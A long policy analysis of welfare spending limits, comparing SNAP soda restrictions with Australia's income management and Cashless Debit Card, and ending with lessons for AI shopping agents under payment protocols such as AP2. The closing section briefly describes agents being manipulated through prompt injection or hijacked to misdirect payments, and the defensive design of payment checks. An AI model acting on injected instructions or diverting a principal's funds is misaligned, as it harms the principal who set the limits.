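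One reason for the difference is that the trial benefits were large compared with what these households normally spent. In the first trial, participants had spent about $274 on groceries in the four weeks before it began, and then received an average of about $310 on their cards every four weeks. Many were therefore not inframarginal, so even standard theory would predict that a ban would affect what they bought. Participants also knew that researchers were reading all their receipts, including those for food bought with their own money, and some may have avoided soda for that reason.

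The trials are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in SNAP, but they give reason not to assume that people who buy less soda will have better diets. Poor measurement may explain some of the lack of effect on diet, since people forget what they ate and a few interviews cannot capture a normal month. But the second trial was designed to improve on the first, ran for longer and still found no benefit, even when it combined the ban with a bonus for fruit and vegetables.

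### What six months of data leave open

The 2026 studies cover six months at most. Five states began their limits in January, but Texas and Florida, the largest of the ten, started in April, and the Florida data cover barely ten weeks.

The effect could shrink as recipients learn to pay for soda with another card, or grow as USDA begins to penalize stores and children get used to drinking less soda. Allcott and colleagues saw no clear trend in either direction. Later studies will have fewer states for comparison, because more limits took effect between July and November and a court canceled three of the original ten. Researchers could use the cancellations as a second test. If mental accounting explains the fall in soda purchases, they should have risen again in Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia once benefits covered soda again.

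Both studies also measure what households brought home, not what they drank. The people in the panels agreed to record their shopping, so they may be more careful shoppers than the average recipient. This would matter if careful shoppers were more likely to notice the new rules, or better at getting around them by paying another way.

### The $1.1 billion estimate

Allcott and colleagues estimate that barring all sugary drinks from SNAP nationwide would bring benefits of about $1.1 billion a year. This figure comes from a model based on the 12.4 percent fall in purchases and several assumptions, not from observed benefits.

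About $800 million of the total is lower health care spending, mostly by the government. To get this figure, the researchers assumed that the fall in purchases would last and that people would not replace the lost calories with other food. They used earlier medical research to estimate the weight loss from fewer calories and the diabetes cases prevented by less sugar. They estimated that after ten years, the average adult recipient would weigh 0.27 pounds less, and there would be about 33,000 fewer new cases of type 2 diabetes. They then calculated the savings using estimates of how much these changes reduce medical costs.

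The other $336 million is the estimated gain to recipients by their own standards, or $8.09 per person per year. It relies on earlier research suggesting that Americans would consume about a third less of these drinks if they had full information and perfect self-control. About 60 percent of the SNAP recipients surveyed said they drank soda more often than they should. But if 10 percent of households could not pay for the drinks another way, the gain would fall to $4.84 per person, because the limit would make the benefit less useful to those households.

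It is reasonable to predict a health benefit, since there is good evidence that sugary drinks contribute to weight gain and diabetes, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The estimate depends most on the assumption that people would not replace the calories. The second Harnack trial gives some reason to doubt this, since participants spent 40 percent less on sugary drinks without a measurable change in calorie intake. The total also leaves out stigma and the cost to stores. If the trade groups' figure of $759 million a year were roughly right for a national ban on sugary drinks, that cost would offset about two-thirds of the estimated benefit.

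### Australia's evaluations

The government's evaluations of the Cashless Debit Card mainly covered drinking, drug use and gambling. These are closer to the government's concerns than a list of purchases is, but they are much harder to measure.

ORIMA Research, a consulting firm, evaluated the first trial for the government and published its final report in 2017. It surveyed cardholders in Ceduna and the East Kimberley about six months after the card was introduced and again in mid-2017. In the second survey, 41 percent of those who had drunk alcohol before the trial said they now drank less often, and 48 percent of those who had gambled or used illegal drugs said they now did so less. Yet 32 percent of cardholders said the card had made their lives worse, while 23 percent said it had made their lives better.

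The survey could not show that the card worked, though the government cited the reductions as evidence that it did. ORIMA had not surveyed the same people before the card was introduced, so it relied on their memory of how much they used to drink. In any group of drinkers, some will be drinking less than they were a year earlier, with or without a card. People who depended on the government for their income also had good reason to give a government evaluator a reassuring answer about drugs.

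In 2018, the national auditor concluded that it was difficult to say whether the trial had reduced social harm. It criticized how the Department of Social Services had collected data and noted that the evaluation had not used all the available administrative records. Records of hospital visits or arrests do not depend on what cardholders remember or are willing to admit, though they have gaps of their own.

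In an evaluation the government released in 2021, University of Adelaide researchers found fairly consistent signs that people were drinking less and some signs that they were gambling less, but could not reach a clear conclusion about drug use. They too relied largely on people's accounts of their own past behavior. They also could not separate the card's effects from those of local alcohol restrictions and support services operating at the same time. In 2022, the auditor found that this second evaluation had similar limitations to the first.

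Researchers at the University of South Australia and Monash University instead used public data for the Ceduna region and found no substantial effect on gambling or on the misuse of alcohol and drugs. These data don't depend on unreliable memories, but they include many people who never had the card. If cardholders accounted for a fifth of the region's gambling and gambled 10 percent less, the regional total would fall by only 2 percent, which ordinary changes from year to year could easily hide. The study is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it could have missed a modest one.

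### Why the American studies can identify a cause

The soda studies had several advantages over these evaluations. The limits began on different dates in ten states, with dozens of other states for comparison. Households were already recording their purchases before the limits began, for reasons unrelated to SNAP. Receipts also record soda purchases much more reliably than people remember what they drank.

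The Australian government introduced its card in a few places, which it chose partly because they had serious problems with alcohol. Places chosen at a particularly bad time often improve somewhat afterward, whatever the government does. With so few sites, a new police operation or the closure of one pub could also change the results. The government could have tested the card better by surveying people in a larger group of similar towns and then choosing at random which towns got it first.

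An older program came closer to this design by accident. In 2007, the Australian government began imposing income management on Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, restricting half of most welfare payments. It introduced the policy in one community after another over about a year, so whether a pregnant woman was subject to it depended partly on where she lived and when she was due. The economists Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn used these differences in timing to study birth records.

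They found that babies exposed to the policy before birth weighed about 85 grams less on average, and that the risk of low birthweight rose by about 3 percentage points. The government had intended the policy to make more money available for food and other essentials, which should, if anything, have led to heavier babies. The comparison is less clean than the American one because the government was making other major changes in the same communities. But birth records do not depend on memory, and the staggered dates make coincidence a less likely explanation.

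The economists suggest that the rushed introduction may have disrupted families' access to their money and caused stress during pregnancy. If so, at least part of the harm came from how the government introduced the policy, and a limit that people have had time to get used to might not have the same effect.

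## Wrong refusals, stigma and other objections from recipients

Recipients object to spending limits for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A mother who has an approved cereal rejected at the till needs a better product list. A man who is ashamed to use his card might be content with one that looks like everyone else's. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks the government shouldn't choose his groceries.

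### Refusals of products that should qualify

The simplest wrong refusals occur in WIC. A till may reject a newly approved cereal because the store has not yet loaded the latest list. Nobody disputes that the cereal qualifies, but the clerk can't add the barcode, so the shopper has to buy the cereal with her own money, choose another or come back later. Faster updates would prevent this wrong refusal, and a quick way to report missing barcodes from the shop would help with others.

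An appeal is useful only if the recipient can wait for the result. An employee whose FSA card is declined for a humidifier can pay with her own money and claim it back. But a mother on WIC who is wrongly refused milk may have no money to spare, and she needs the milk that day, so a correct decision three weeks later helps her very little.

The new SNAP limits have produced harder cases. In November 2026, recipients sued USDA over the limits in the 18 states that the June ruling did not affect. *SNAP benefits update* (Blake, 2026) describes two of these recipients. A woman in Idaho has several chronic conditions that make it hard to regulate her blood pressure, heart rate and blood sugar. She relied on electrolyte drinks and on nutrition and granola bars, some of which she can no longer buy with SNAP. According to the lawsuit, she has often been dehydrated since the limit began, and her kidney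 function has worsened. A woman in Oklahoma lives in a hotel room without a kitchen and drinks soda to relieve gas trapped in her esophagus.

No court has tested these claims, and two cases can't show how many people have similar needs. The main legal claim, which succeeded in June, is that USDA had no authority to approve the limits. A judge could therefore decide the whole case without ruling on anyone's health.

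The administration answers that SNAP should not subsidize products linked to diabetes and other chronic diseases. USDA has also pointed out that recipients can still buy the barred items with cash. That is a reasonable reply to households that spend plenty of their own money on food, but not to households that have almost no money of their own.

A state could exempt particular products, as Colorado proposes to do with some meal-replacement drinks. This could work for electrolyte drinks, although healthy people would benefit too. But exempting soda to help the woman in Oklahoma would end the limit, so she would need a personal exemption, probably based on a doctor's letter. The technology seems manageable, since tills already recognize FSA cards by their numbers, and a state could give exempt recipients a separate range of card numbers. But some recipients would struggle to get the letter,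 and a medical exemption would not help someone whose only problem is having no kitchen.

### Rent, bills and sellers that take only cash

In Australia, restricted payments covered rent and electricity as well as groceries, so a failed payment could do more damage. Witnesses described many failures to a parliamentary human rights committee in 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* sets out their evidence, which covers both the older BasicsCard and the newer cards.

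Researchers at the University of Queensland found that when the government moved people onto income management, their automatic bill payments lapsed and they were charged late fees. NAAJA, a legal service for Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory, told the committee about a social housing provider with 70 families at risk of eviction because their rent had not come through. That figure is secondhand and doesn't show how many families lost their homes, but a single missed payment can be far more serious than a refused soda purchase.

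These are mostly faults of administration. Officials could move each automatic payment to the new account before restricting any money, and protect tenants from eviction while they trace a missing transfer. The restrictions also helped some people budget. The department responsible told the committee about a man who called his restricted payment "Sunday money" because it lasted until the Sunday before his next one.

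Problems with cash-only purchases are harder to fix. Parents said they could not pay for school excursions or community fairs, and others had trouble with bus fares and laundromats. A student who wanted secondhand textbooks had to get approval and then wait, so she lost them to buyers who could pay at once. NAAJA's clients could not buy a used refrigerator from a private seller online. Some took out payday loans or leased appliances instead, and paid more than double or triple the price.

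A list of approved sellers doesn't help if the seller has no card terminal. The government could allow transfers to private sellers, but a A$200 transfer for a refrigerator looks the same as a A$200 transfer to a friend who hands back the cash. It could also restrict a smaller share of the payment, but that would leave more money for drink and gambling as well as for bus fares. Same-day approval of individual purchases would be a fair compromise for refrigerators and textbooks, but not for laundromats.

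Single Mother Families Australia, an advocacy group, told the committee that the cards stopped women from putting money aside to leave a violent partner. Being able to ask an official for permission would not help a woman who is saving in secret, because she needs money that her partner can't trace, and asking may itself be dangerous.

Whether a card used a list of approved sellers or a list of barred ones affected ordinary shopping. The BasicsCard worked only at approved sellers, and in 2017 the legal scholar Liesel Spencer found that these did not include the cheapest food shops in Bankstown, in western Sydney. No shop in the town center that took the card sold halal meat. A card that works everywhere except at barred sellers avoids most of this problem, as long as the shop takes cards.

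Any card also depends on a working network. *Confirmation compulsory income management must go is welcome*, a statement from the Australian Council of Social Service, cites reports that an internet outage left people in the Northern Territory unable to buy food with these cards for days. Shoppers with cash could presumably still buy food.

### Shame at the till

The BasicsCard showed everyone in the checkout line that its holder was on welfare and that the government controlled her money. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, an Aboriginal Elder recalled a young white clerk stopping her to check whether the card covered her shopping. The Elder left the goods and went to another store. The department said shame about the card had come up consistently in its own consultations.

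The committee also heard about a study in which researchers from four universities carried out 114 in-depth interviews in Playford, Shepparton, Ceduna and Hinkler and surveyed 199 people across Australia. NACCHO, which represents Aboriginal community health services, said the study found an overwhelming number of negative experiences, including stigma, shame and frustration. Interviews can't establish how many cardholders feel that way. The University of Queensland's findings on unpaid bills probably come from the same project, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

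Some of this shame comes from features that the government could change. It could issue a card that looks like an ordinary bank card, and have the till check the goods so that a clerk doesn't have to question anyone. Shops also had to send a cardholder's refund to the welfare agency, which then put it into her restricted account. Refunding the card directly would keep the agency out of disputes over faulty goods.

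The American evidence comes closer to measuring an effect. Allcott and colleagues surveyed about 4,450 SNAP households in December 2025, before any state limit had begun, and again in July 2026. All three measures of stigma rose in states with limits compared with states without them.

| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Average before, in states with limits | Increase in points | Increase in standard deviations |
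|---|---|---|---|
| How often the recipient felt judged when paying with SNAP | 2.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Agreement that the state's SNAP policies are disrespectful | About 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Agreement that they take away personal freedom | About 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

A score of 2 on the question about feeling judged means "rarely". The increase of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 in every 100 recipients moving up one step, for example from "rarely" to "sometimes", with no change among the rest. The average change is small, but it is a real harm in a program with tens of millions of recipients.

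The researchers also had half the respondents read a description of the limits at the start of the survey and the other half at the end. Reading it first roughly doubled the effect on answers to the questions about disrespect and freedom, but made little difference to how often people remembered feeling judged. The researchers take this as a sign that the limits caused the change in attitudes. It also means the size of the effect depends on how much people are thinking about the limits when they answer.

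Better design could reduce the feeling of being judged. A till that quietly charges the soda to a second card should cause less embarrassment than a clerk who announces that SNAP won't cover it. Design would do much less about disrespect and lost freedom, because those are objections to the policy itself.

Stigma could also drive people out of the program. Slightly more households left SNAP in the states with limits than in other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The states with limits had also already been losing households slightly faster the year before.

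### Whether the provider may choose at all

Among people who opposed the SNAP limits, the most common reason was that the government should let people make their own decisions. Concern about recipients feeling judged came next. The argument from choice can be set out in four steps:

1. Adults have a right to decide how to spend their own income, unless there is good reason to think that a particular person can't manage it or will use it to harm others.
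2. A welfare payment becomes the recipient's own income once the law entitles her to it.
3. Living in a certain region, or spending a certain time on a certain benefit, is not a good reason to think that she can't manage her money.
4. A government that restricts her payment on those grounds therefore wrongs her, even if the card never refuses an allowed purchase and nobody at the till notices it.

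Defenders of the restrictions usually reply that benefit money is not the recipient's in the way her wages are. Taxpayers provide it for a purpose, and a provider may set terms, just as an employer who pays for business travel may refuse to pay for wine. The recipient still has more than she would without the program.

Defenders of recipients answer that welfare is an entitlement, not a gift, because the law gives it to everyone who meets the conditions, and many of those people have paid taxes for years. Almost nobody thinks a government may attach any terms it likes. It could not, for example, require people to attend a particular church to collect unemployment benefits. So the fact that the money is public can't settle the argument, and the government also has to show that this particular restriction is reasonable.

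That is much easier for SNAP than for Australian income management. SNAP has always been a food benefit, and recipients may spend the rest of their income as they like. The new soda limits narrow what the benefit can buy but don't restrict wages or cash welfare. Income management restricts a payment that people would otherwise receive as cash and that may be all they have to live on. They can refuse the terms only by giving up the payment.

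Even if the money belongs to the recipient, restrictions can be defended as a way to protect other people, especially children who go hungry when a parent gambles. This can justify restricting a parent who does gamble the money away, but it is a weak reason to restrict everyone in a region. In the University of Queensland study, 87 percent of respondents reported no problem with alcohol, 95 percent none with drugs and 91 percent none with gambling. People tend to understate such problems, but the true rates would have to be several times higher than reported for most people under the restrictions to have one.

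Recipients disagree about limits. In July 2026, Allcott and colleagues found that 28 percent of SNAP recipients strongly opposed the limits on soft drinks and candy, while 18 percent strongly supported them. Among other Americans, 11 percent strongly opposed the limits and 34 percent strongly supported them. The limits had no measurable effect on recipients' support for them.

### Volunteers and conscripts

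Some Australians have chosen income management and value it. The NPY Women's Council, which works with Aboriginal people in the central desert, told the committee about people with brain injuries who used it to make sure they could pay their basic living costs. It said the successes came when people had identified the strategy for themselves. According to evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, just over half the participants in the government's consultations wanted to leave income management and nearly as many wanted to stay. Many in both groups wanted to make that decision themselves.

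Compulsory income management looks much worse than the voluntary kind in the available surveys. In the University of Queensland study, 87 percent of respondents saw no benefit in it. But comparing them with volunteers can't show the effect of compulsion, because people volunteer when they expect the restriction to help. A man who asks for a limit because he gambles may do well with one, but that doesn't show how a limit would affect a neighbor who doesn't gamble and never asked for one.

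The Family Responsibilities Commission in Cape York, in northern Queensland, tries to combine the two. Nearly all its decision-makers are Indigenous. Before local commissioners restrict a person's money, they invite the person to a conference, where he or she can agree to an arrangement. The commissioners impose an order only as a last resort, and it expires after three to 12 months. Anyone under an order can ask for a review. In 2020–21 there were as many voluntary arrangements as compulsory ones, and by 2022–23 there were about twice as many.

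The commission presents this growth as a sign of people taking responsibility. It may be, but a person who volunteers when the commission could order the same thing is not entirely free. The commission says it needs some power of compulsion to be effective.

Matthew Gray and J. Rob Bray, who had evaluated income management in the Northern Territory, praised the commission for looking at each person's circumstances. Padraic Gibson, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, thought the model still rested on the idea that Indigenous people can't manage money, despite Indigenous involvement. Elise Klein, a policy scholar at the Australian National University, warned against copying the model elsewhere because community panels in Ceduna and the East Kimberley had gone badly and misused people's private information.

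A purely voluntary card has worked too. Before income management reached the Northern Territory, an Aboriginal-owned chain of stores offered a food card. Customers decided how much to put on it and which relatives could use it, so a parent could send a child to the shop with money that would buy only healthy food. Bray told the committee that the card was working quite well until the compulsory BasicsCard displaced it.

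### The concentration on Aboriginal communities

The government suspended the Racial Discrimination Act to introduce income management in the Northern Territory in 2007. Since 2010, the main rules have referred to location, type of payment and time on that payment, not race. They can apply to anyone in the Territory who has received certain benefits for more than one of the past two years, including parents on a payment designed to last until their child starts school.

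Compulsory income management still disproportionately affects Indigenous people in the Northern Territory. In 2024, Klein and the geographer Francis Markham estimated that about 36 percent of working-age Indigenous people in the Territory were on it, compared with less than 0.2 percent of working-age adults nationally. In *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022*, Markham and Klein (2026) report that the program covered 33,069 people by July 2026, 94 percent of them in the Territory and 82 percent First Nations. Only 6 percent had opted in, and officials had individually assessed 1 percent.

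The department said it had tried to minimize any disproportionate impact. Its best defense is that the rules apply equally to a white and an Aboriginal jobseeker in the same town. But the government chose where to apply the rules, and long-term unemployment in remote communities often reflects a shortage of jobs more than anything about the person. NAAJA compared the program with financial guardianship. The law presumes that a person with dementia can manage her money until a medical report shows otherwise, while income management presumes that a whole class of people can't and makes each person prove otherwise.

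The human rights committee, which a Labor member chaired, found a considerable risk that the program breached the rights to social security, privacy, and equality and non-discrimination. A parliamentary finding, unlike a court judgment, does not bind the government. The first item in the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* is to make income management voluntary, with a transition period. Markham and Klein wrote in September 2026 that the government had still not responded.

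### Getting an exemption

The Australian rules do allow exemptions. A parent can apply for one by showing, for example, that her children attend school or are vaccinated. Full-time students, apprentices and people who receive only a small part payment can also qualify. Gray and Bray told the committee that a jobseeker without children usually has to find a job that pays enough or stop claiming benefits.

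An exemption lasts at most 12 months, and the person must then reapply with new documents. NAAJA estimated that each application takes at least 25 hours of legal work. One of its clients, a mother of two in a remote community, had been on income management for 13 years. Her lawyer spent more than 20 hours collecting school and medical records, and five months later the client had no decision. At 25 hours each, applications for all of the roughly 31,000 people forced onto the program would take about 780,000 hours a year, the work of more than 400 full-time lawyers.

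Most people who apply now succeed. The department gave the committee these success rates, which are for income management and not for the Cashless Debit Card:

| Year | Non-Indigenous applicants | Indigenous applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 81 percent | 34 percent |
| 2022 | 96 percent | 75 percent |
| 2024 | 98 percent | 91 percent |

The gap between the two groups has narrowed a great deal, but these rates count only people who applied, so very few people may be getting out even with a 91 percent success rate. Shelley Bielefeld, a legal scholar who interviewed cardholders, found that many thought the process was too difficult or had given up on regaining control of their money.

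A person can also challenge a decision, first inside the agency and then outside it. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centers, told the committee that the legislation was impenetrable even to people experienced in interpreting statutes, and that the government's website gave only generic advice on appeals.

The committee recommended letting people leave income management permanently and giving longer exemptions. It also wanted people to be able to apply on the ground that they don't need income management, and the government to publish data on refusals. Individual assessments would cost more, and a network of rural legal services warned that regular reviews would dramatically increase the program's costs. The cost is a real objection to a compulsory program with reviews, but a voluntary program would not need them.

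### The card's end and its successor

Labor won the 2022 election after promising to end compulsory income management. The new government then announced that it would abolish the cashless debit card and make income management voluntary in Ceduna, the East Kimberley, the Goldfields, and Bundaberg and Hervey Bay (Department of Social Services, *Empowering communities with the abolition of the cashless debit card program*). Cape York kept its own system.

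People in the Northern Territory did not get the same choice. Some had moved voluntarily from the BasicsCard to the Cashless Debit Card, and the government put them back on compulsory income management when the newer card ended. In 2023, it introduced a program called enhanced income management, with a SmartCard that uses the Cashless Debit Card's technology. *Senator Lidia Thorpe's Dissenting Report* had called for the new program to be voluntary, with a right to leave at any time and an expiry date.

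In May 2024, the University of Adelaide reviewed the effects of abolishing the card. In Bundaberg and Hervey Bay, respondents generally said that leaving the card had helped people manage their finances, and the reviewers saw no effect on alcohol misuse, gambling or community safety. However, there were reports of financial coercion after the card ended. Most former users reportedly welcomed its end, but the department told the human rights committee that the review had not counted how many respondents supported abolition. The review is therefore more useful for identifying who gained and who lost than for judging which group was larger.

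The government had set expiry dates for parts of the successor program, which gave it time to consult communities. It removed those dates in June 2026. According to the Greens' press release *Labor extends racist and failed compulsory income management indefinitely* (2026), the change deleted clauses that would have automatically repealed four sets of rules made in 2023. "Indefinitely" is a slight exaggeration, since Markham and Klein expect that Parliament will have to revisit the program in 2033. They also report that the government budgeted A$202.7 million over five years for income management and A$49.5 million a year after that.

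The Greens tried to overturn the change in the Senate on September 7, but Labor and the opposition Coalition voted them down. The next day, the government released its consultation reports. Markham and Klein read them as showing that people want participation to be voluntary.

*Labor rewrites history on cashless welfare as it quietly traps people* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes ministers defending the decision. Malarndirri McCarthy, the minister for Indigenous Australians, said that Labor had promised to abolish only the Cashless Debit Card and that First Nations people had at times asked to keep the BasicsCard.

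McCarthy's account of the promise is wrong. RMIT's *Promise check* records that Labor also pledged to make the BasicsCard largely voluntary, and the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Summary of proposal* shows that the party's costed plan was to abolish both the card and mandatory income management from July 1, 2022. SBS reported that McCarthy herself had called an earlier card bill racially discriminatory. She is probably right that some people want to keep the BasicsCard, but that supports a voluntary program, which would let them keep it.

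The Federal Register of Legislation lists the instrument that made the June change, the *Social Security (Administration) Legislation Amendment (Income Management and Enhanced Income Management) Instrument* (2026), as no longer in force after October 13. This probably does not restore the expiry dates, because Australian law routinely repeals amending instruments once they have taken effect, without undoing their amendments.

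A Senate committee was still examining the change at the time of the vote. It held a hearing in mid-September, and most submissions it had received by the day of the vote opposed compulsory income management. The committee does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026.

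## Applying the evidence to AI agents that make purchases

Benefit programs limit the spending of people who often disagree with the limits. A person who gives an AI agent a budget usually chooses the limit herself, and the agent should be working for her, so some of the problems that benefit agencies face do not arise. Other problems come from what sellers and card issuers can see, or from how sellers make money, and these do not depend on who is shopping.

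A finding from benefit programs should apply to agents if whatever caused it is also present when an agent shops. Little direct evidence exists for checking such judgments. The closest published test appears to be *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), in which shopping agents had to fill a basket using a budget and coupons. The best of 22 configurations succeeded on 61.2 percent of 291 tasks. This result measures how well agents shop, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a payment limit stops a bad purchase. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents pay, describes how often shopping agents get the right approval across a complete purchase as an open question. Most conclusions about agents and spending limits are therefore inferences from how payments work and from tests of agents on other tasks.

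### What a payment mandate can check

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for agents that buy things. AP2 records the principal's limits in signed digital statements called mandates. The companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate, which covers the money, and the seller receives a checkout mandate, which covers the goods.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a principal wants a particular pair of sneakers and will not be present for the purchase:

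1. The agent drafts the limits, which are one pair of the sneakers, from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour.
2. The principal reads the limits on a screen that the agent does not control, confirms her identity and signs.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs a description of the basket.
4. The agent adds its own signature and sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the principal's card details. That company checks the seller, the amount and the expiry time before it releases a payment credential.
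5. The agent sends the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the basket with the approved product codes and takes the payment.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The payment company receives the seller's name, the amount and a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed basket, but it never learns that the principal bought sneakers. Anyone who later obtains the basket can recompute the code to check that the goods and price haven't been altered. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a checkout standard that works with AP2, the signature on the buyer's side also covers the shop's signature, which ties both parties to the same basket.

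Each of these checks has a close equivalent in benefit programs:

| Check on an agent's payment | Who makes it | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sellers | Payment company or card issuer | Merchant-level block |
| Amount, total budget and expiry | Payment company or card issuer | Balance on a benefit card |
| Approved product codes | Seller | Item-level check |
| Signed basket and receipts | Principal, or whoever settles a dispute | Substantiation |

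AP2's product check is stricter than a SNAP till's in one respect. The basket must match the mandate exactly, so a mandate for shoes and socks fails if the socks have sold out, and the agent cannot split the list between two orders. A SNAP till would charge for whatever eligible goods were in the basket.

Card payments give the principal a second safeguard. According to You and colleagues, the issuer can create a card credential for one purpose and check the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. A rival protocol from OpenAI and Stripe also relies on this kind of restricted credential.

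On a public blockchain, no issuer stands between the agent and the seller. The software contract that runs the digital currency checks only the fields the payer's wallet signed. If the principal approved order 52 but the signature covers only the seller and the amount, the contract will accept the same payment for order 53.

A study by You and colleagues examined 26,653 payments on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase, and found that anyone holding a payment's signature could have completed it in 98.7 percent of cases. The risk is limited because the signature usually fixes the seller and the amount, so someone who intercepts it cannot send the money to himself. He can still delay the payment or use it to claim a second order at the same price.

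The researchers built a contract that closes these gaps for an extra $0.00018 per payment. But the median payment in their sample was about half a cent, so the fix would raise the cost of settling a typical payment from 13 percent of its value to 16 percent. Without the fix, a standard blockchain payment gives the principal roughly as much control as a merchant-level block, because the principal can control who gets the money and how much, but not what they supply in return.

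### Mixed sellers and product lists

A merchant-level block works no better on an agent's purchases than on a person's, because the payment company still sees only the store and the total. AP2's designers kept this limit to protect the buyer's privacy. The problem is probably worse online, where one large store may sell toner, headphones and gift cards. A principal could approve only specialist shops, but the agent would then miss many legitimate purchases and some of the lowest prices, as BasicsCard holders did in western Sydney.

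Item-level checks should be easier to apply to purchases by agents than to purchases by people. An online store already has a code for each product in the basket, and it has no shelves to label or clerks to train. Small sellers would still have to pay the fixed cost of new software, as they do in SNAP. AP2 lets a seller hand the checking to its payment processor, which could spread that cost over many sellers.

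Writing the list remains difficult, because a principal who wants her agent to buy "office supplies" would have to name thousands of products. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of rule, so a single rule could presumably cover a whole category. But every seller would need software that could process the rule, since AP2 treats an unknown rule as a failed check. Somebody would also have to decide whether a desk lamp is an office supply. A shared list like the one SIGIS keeps for health products would save each principal from deciding this alone.

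The agent could also draft the list, as it does under AP2, so that the principal only has to sign it. This is convenient, but she may sign a long list without reading it closely. If the agent has misunderstood her, or someone has manipulated the agent, her signature makes the bad list valid.

Language models can improve on a till in one respect, by considering what a purchase is for. The office manager's messages may indicate to an agent that she wants the lamp for the reception desk, while a till registers only the lamp. However, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires sellers and payment companies to do their checking in conventional code rather than rely on the agent, which it treats as a potential attacker. The protocol's documentation explains that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden or misleading text changes what an agent does.

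That caution seems right. Like a letter of medical necessity, an agent's account of why it needs a lamp starts from a product it already plans to buy. The account can help the principal decide, but it should not replace her approval.

AP2 also leaves the product check to the seller, which earns money when the sale goes through. SNAP has the same weakness, and USDA deals with it by sending undercover shoppers. AP2 relies more on evidence, since a seller that ignores the approved product codes leaves a signed basket that proves it did so. How much this deters sellers will depend on whether anybody looks at the baskets, and AP2 leaves disputes to others.

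### How cheaply someone can open a shop

Trafficking in SNAP has three main causes. A sale record does not prove that goods changed hands, the customer gains from the false sale and so does not complain, and the owner of a small shop has little legitimate business to lose.

The first cause is clearly present when agents make purchases. A seller can sign a basket that lists printer paper, collect the money and ship nothing. The signature proves only what the seller claimed to sell.

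The second cause depends on whose money the agent is spending. A principal who buys for herself loses $200 if the paper never arrives, so she will complain, and cardholders already have remedies for such ordinary fraud. But an employee who directs an agent to spend his employer's money is in much the same position as a SNAP recipient. He could share the proceeds of a false sale and would have good reason to keep quiet. Someone who has gained control of an agent by manipulating it has a similar motive. The agent has no personal need for cash, so it should have less reason than a person to start such a scheme.

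The third cause could be much stronger in markets built for agents. Dishonest owners get into SNAP despite its inspections and stocking rules, and an online seller of data or software may need no premises or stock. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that deal with sellers they have never encountered. Agents find these sellers through the sellers' own published descriptions, identity verification systems, or records of past payments.

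A seller can write and publish its own description with almost no effort. A good payment history takes longer to build, so a seller that has one has something to lose. Sellers that take cards must also find a bank willing to serve them, while anyone can set up an address to receive money on a public blockchain. How much it costs to create a convincing new seller is important but unknown, and it probably varies a great deal between markets.

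The cost of creating a new seller determines which penalties work. Suppose it is $10 and a false sale brings in $100. If the market bans the seller after one sale, its owner has still made $90 and can start again under another name. USDA had a milder version of this problem when owners transferred their shops to relatives.

A deposit that the seller forfeits for cheating would work better. With a $500 deposit, an owner caught making one false sale would lose far more than the sale earned. The principal could instead restrict the agent to sellers she already knows, but she would lose some of the benefit of having an agent search the market. A third option is to hold the money until the goods arrive. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol can hold payments this way, but You et al. found that only 0.5 percent of the payments in their sample used it.

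USDA also looks for suspicious patterns in store transactions, and a payment company could do the same with agents' purchases. But it could not afford to have analysts review many of them when the typical payment is half a cent, because even a few seconds of an analyst's time costs more than that.

### Valid payments for the wrong thing

Resale is hard to detect because a record of a legitimate purchase doesn't show what happened to the goods afterward. Similarly, a mandate can prove that an agent bought approved toner for $300, but not that the toner went to the principal's office and stayed there.

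An agent's payment can also be valid but out of date. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The principal approves the original recipients and one alternative for each, and allows at most one payment to go to an alternative. She then redirects the payment of 12 units, but the payment system cannot confirm her decision before the money is due.

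Someone who has taken control of the agent can exploit this interval. One possible safeguard is to limit the total amount that can go to alternative recipients. That limit must be at least 12 units for the correct payment to go through. But the agent could then send 12 units to the old recipient and three payments of 4 to alternatives that the principal did not choose, so all 24 units would go to the wrong places. If the system allows only one payment to any alternative, the worst possible loss is 16 units.

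Each of these payments would have an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature. The researchers show that no system could do better than 16 units in this case without knowing which plan was current. On larger sets of payments, counting the changes cut the worst-case loss by a modest 3 to 17 percent or so compared with capping the amount. A short expiry time, which AP2's documentation recommends, should also help by giving a mandate less time to go out of date.

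AP2 protects better against credential theft than SNAP's magnetic-stripe cards do, and in this respect is much closer to a chip card. An AP2 mandate that an agent can use in the principal's absence works only with that agent's secret key, so a thief who copied only the mandate could not spend with it.

### Why an agent may not behave like a shopper

The 12 to 13 percent fall in SNAP households' soda purchases probably came from mental accounting, and we have no good reason to expect the same fall from an AI agent. If a principal asked for cola and gave her agent two accounts, one of which barred soda, the agent would probably pay from the other.

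*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), which covered financial behavior rather than grocery shopping, provides some indirect evidence for this. It found that, without special prompting, language models tend more than people do toward the reasoning that economic theory recommends. However, suitable prompts could shift several of the measures, so an agent's instructions might introduce habits it would not otherwise show.

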